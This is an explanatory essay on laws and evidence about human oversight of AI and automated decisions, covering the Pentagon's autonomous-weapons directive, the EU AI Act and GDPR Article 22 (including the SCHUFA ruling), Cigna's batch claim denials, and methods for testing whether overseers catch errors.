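The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. People must exercise judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

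The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, as Michael Horowitz, who oversaw its last update, emphasises in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Pentagon officials often talk as if it did. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Democracy Now! broadcast Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, saying that people will always decide what to shoot and when. Both statements describe practice, which commanders can change more easily than a law.

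The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to a person appears to fall into this category, so the strictest reviews would cover a drone that picks its own target but not the program that gave an officer 1,000 targets. The directive also doesn't set a minimum review time per target or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

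In 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A Senate bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and apply it to planning attacks with AI, including with systems like Maven, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

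A supplier can also limit how its AI is used, but the limits may not hold if the customer objects. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

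Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty or even a definition. About 30 countries want a ban, but the United States doesn't support one, and the talks require consensus. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said that the negotiators' draft text was good enough to start formal negotiations. The Cove, an Australian army website, lists their statement alongside the differing British, American and NATO standards. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed a separate, non-binding American declaration on responsible military AI.

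The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system that sends its list to an officer falls outside that description, even if the officer has only 20 seconds to approve each name.

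## Laws that require human oversight

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons appears to leave out software that only recommends targets to an officer. European lawmakers have been stricter about civilian software that gives advice. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, will require human oversight of programs that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, even if a person makes the final decision. An older EU law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. The AI Act relies on somebody being able to supervise the software well enough to protect the people it affects, and the medical experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that anyone can.

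### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to do five things. The table applies these five things to a loan officer who sees a credit score for each applicant.

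| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, and notice if the model starts refusing far more of them |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score may colour her view of the whole application |
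| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what chance of default a score of 40 stands for |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Lend to someone with a low score |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the model off and assess applications by hand |

Clause (a) is probably the hardest to satisfy. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. The loan officer is in an even weaker position, because a bad loan can take years to fail and she never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. Gaube and colleagues would give the work of spotting gradual faults to a separate "systemic" layer of oversight, where people study results from many cases over days or weeks. The Act allows this, but a bank that relies on the loan officer alone will probably miss such a fault.

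Clause (b) only concerns awareness, which may not be enough, since bad advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Clauses (d) and (e) guarantee nominal control. A bank can easily stop a credit model, at least while it still employs people who can assess an application without the model.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Developers must enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system could comply even if its overseers rarely catch its errors.

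The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face among millions of photographs. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The untrained volunteers in the face-matching study accepted 21% of the most similar pairs of strangers and 67% of the true matches. If two such people made unrelated mistakes, both would accept only about 4% of those pairs of strangers, but also only 45% of the true matches. Real reviewers would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second person would lower both rates by less than this.

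The two-person rule doesn't apply to police or border agencies where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. But Article 26 bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the basis of such a match. This comes closer to requiring an independent check, such as finding out where the suspect was that day.

### Who must provide what, and from when

The Act divides the work between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. The provider either builds oversight measures into the product or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the deployer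 must suspend its use and report the problem. A deployer that uses the system for a purpose listed in Annex III must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. A provider could recommend a limit in its instructions, which deployers have to follow, but a company that sells its software as a way to save staff time has little reason to.

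These duties don't apply yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In July, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the rules through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

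The high-risk rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private bank starts using a credit model in November 2027, the rules will apply to the model only if someone significantly changes its design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened related requirements. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission can also now limit the oversight requirements for some regulated products if other EU laws protect people equally well.

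### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

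A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having its software recommend and somebody else decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy.

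The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It reasoned in three steps.

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because a bank that received a score that was too low refused the loan in almost all cases.

So the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges also said that SCHUFA's reading would have created a gap, because the agency, having made no decision, wouldn't have had to explain its method, and the bank generally didn't know the method and so couldn't have explained it. They left the German court to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception.

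The court's reasoning matters for every tool that only advises. Suppose two banks buy the same credit score. One refuses 99% of applicants who fall below a certain number, while staff at the other study each file and lend to a third of such applicants. By that reasoning, the score is probably an automated decision at the first bank and may be only advice at the second. Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent would then depend partly on how the customer uses the score.

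The same reasoning seems to cover a recruiter who sees only a shortlist, since the software has in effect rejected everyone it left off. But the court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a loan officer who usually agrees with the score isn't necessarily careless, just as a programmer who usually approves an agent's requests isn't. The judgment sensibly gives the applicant rights whenever the score largely settles the matter, whether or not anyone was at fault.

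Those rights may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states' governments appeared to have dropped this change from a draft compromise. The governments agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the law cannot change without the European Parliament's agreement.

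### An average of 1.2 seconds

An American case shows how little a legal requirement for human review can achieve. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software used by the health insurer Cigna. It checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

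According to the report, the doctors could reject claims in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that matched codes, didn't use AI, and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. These are fair points about the software, and matching codes isn't superhuman, just as Robodebt's comparison of income records wasn't. But these points don't explain what a doctor could have contributed in 1.2 seconds. Patients whose claims Cigna refused could also be left with the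 bill for a test they had already had.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that an algorithm had decided instead. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge only considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so the ruling didn't establish that Cigna had broken the law.

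California has since tightened its rules with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Under the act, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

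This improves on a rule that only requires a doctor's signature, since nobody can consider a medical history without opening the file. The law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" and reviews that take place after treatment, so two of Cigna's answers would not exempt a system like PxDx. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and regulators would have to inspect records to find out whether doctors read the files. State insurance law also mostly doesn't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these employers cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

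### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks such failures are a predictable result of the rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to a person, and some required the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

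1. These policies let governments use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
2. Experiments suggest that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.
3. So oversight leaves the algorithm's flaws in place.
4. Because a person is involved, the algorithm looks safer than it is, and officials and vendors can blame that person when it fails.

If Green is right, a bad oversight rule can be worse than none. Without it, an agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

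*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's marking of student tests. They were told that university regulations required a human overseer. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which could miss errors in the others.

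However, the second step of Green's argument is too general. The Swedish breast-screening trial suggests that people can do some oversight jobs well, particularly if they can examine the evidence themselves.

This objection doesn't defeat Green's proposal, because the proposal doesn't assume that oversight always fails. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The Swedish programme could have submitted its trial results as evidence. Robodebt's managers would have had to show that staff with targets for the number of notices would still catch wrong ones.

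Few agencies have tested the way they make decisions now. If an agency must show that a new system works but not that the old one does, it may keep overworked caseworkers who make more mistakes than the algorithm would. Requiring the same evidence for both would be fairer but cost more, and a small town might not be able to afford a trial of either.

### What people contribute besides accuracy

Green's critics can answer that accuracy was never the only purpose of oversight. Faas and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that oversight ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Dignity is another argument for it, because someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want a person to listen to them and give reasons, even if the outcome stays the same.

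These are good reasons to involve people, but they don't justify every kind of involvement. A doctor who rejects claims in batches can't explain any individual refusal, and the patient never speaks to the doctor. People can also be held accountable for harm they had no power to prevent, which is close to Green's complaint about blame.

Appeals fit these purposes better than routine approval, and they can catch errors more efficiently. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. As in the earlier example, a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 3% of the right decisions. Assume that 30% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 2% of those rightly refused.

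| | Files to read | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review every refusal | 1,000 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Review appeals only | 34 | 9 | 0.6 | 41.6 |

Appeals do better here because applicants have already picked out the doubtful cases, which lets the reviewer spend almost 30 times as long on each file. The applicant may also supply evidence the system never had, such as proof that a debt belonged to somebody else, which makes an appeal more of an independent check than a second look at the same score.

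But 35 of the wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and they may be those least able to deal with the paperwork. In a document about adding one test to PxDx, reported by ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal a refusal. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would correct one or two of the 50 errors. An organisation that relies on appeals therefore also needs to check a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

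### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, so regulators will need a way to check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off between using checklists and testing the overseers themselves. A checklist takes little work, but an organisation can tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. Testing the overseers is more informative, but it takes far more work and may need repeating whenever the software or the setting changes.

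A good checklist can still show that an oversight arrangement cannot work. Faas and colleagues use four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets all of them. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they mustn't be exhausted, for instance), and the intention to do the job properly. A doctor who rejects claims without opening the files may have the power to approve them, but lacks the knowledge. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge, and much less with exhaustion or motivation, which depend on the employer.

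Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding standards. The first requires the overseer to take over when the system fails, the second to detect its errors and decide whether to override them, and the third to rely on it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. A regulator should decide which standard applies before testing overseers, because someone who can keep a hospital running when the software crashes may be very poor at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

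Organisations already have some of the data they need. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. Counting overrides isn't enough, since a reviewer who often overrides the system may be replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Someone has to determine the correct answer in a sample of cases, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

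Planting known errors is a more direct test, but it needs many cases. Suppose a bank mixes 20 planted errors with 300 correct outputs. The loan officer catches 12 of the errors (60%) and wrongly overturns nine of the correct outputs (3%). With samples this small, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and her true overturn rate from about 1.4% to 5.6%. By the break-even rule, the model error rate above which her review helps could then be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the bank can't tell from this test whether her review helps.

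A bank with many loan officers can pool their results to see more clearly how well its oversight works overall, though it would learn less about each officer. It also has to plant errors that resemble the model's real ones. If the planted errors are much easier to spot, the bank will conclude that its oversight works when it doesn't.
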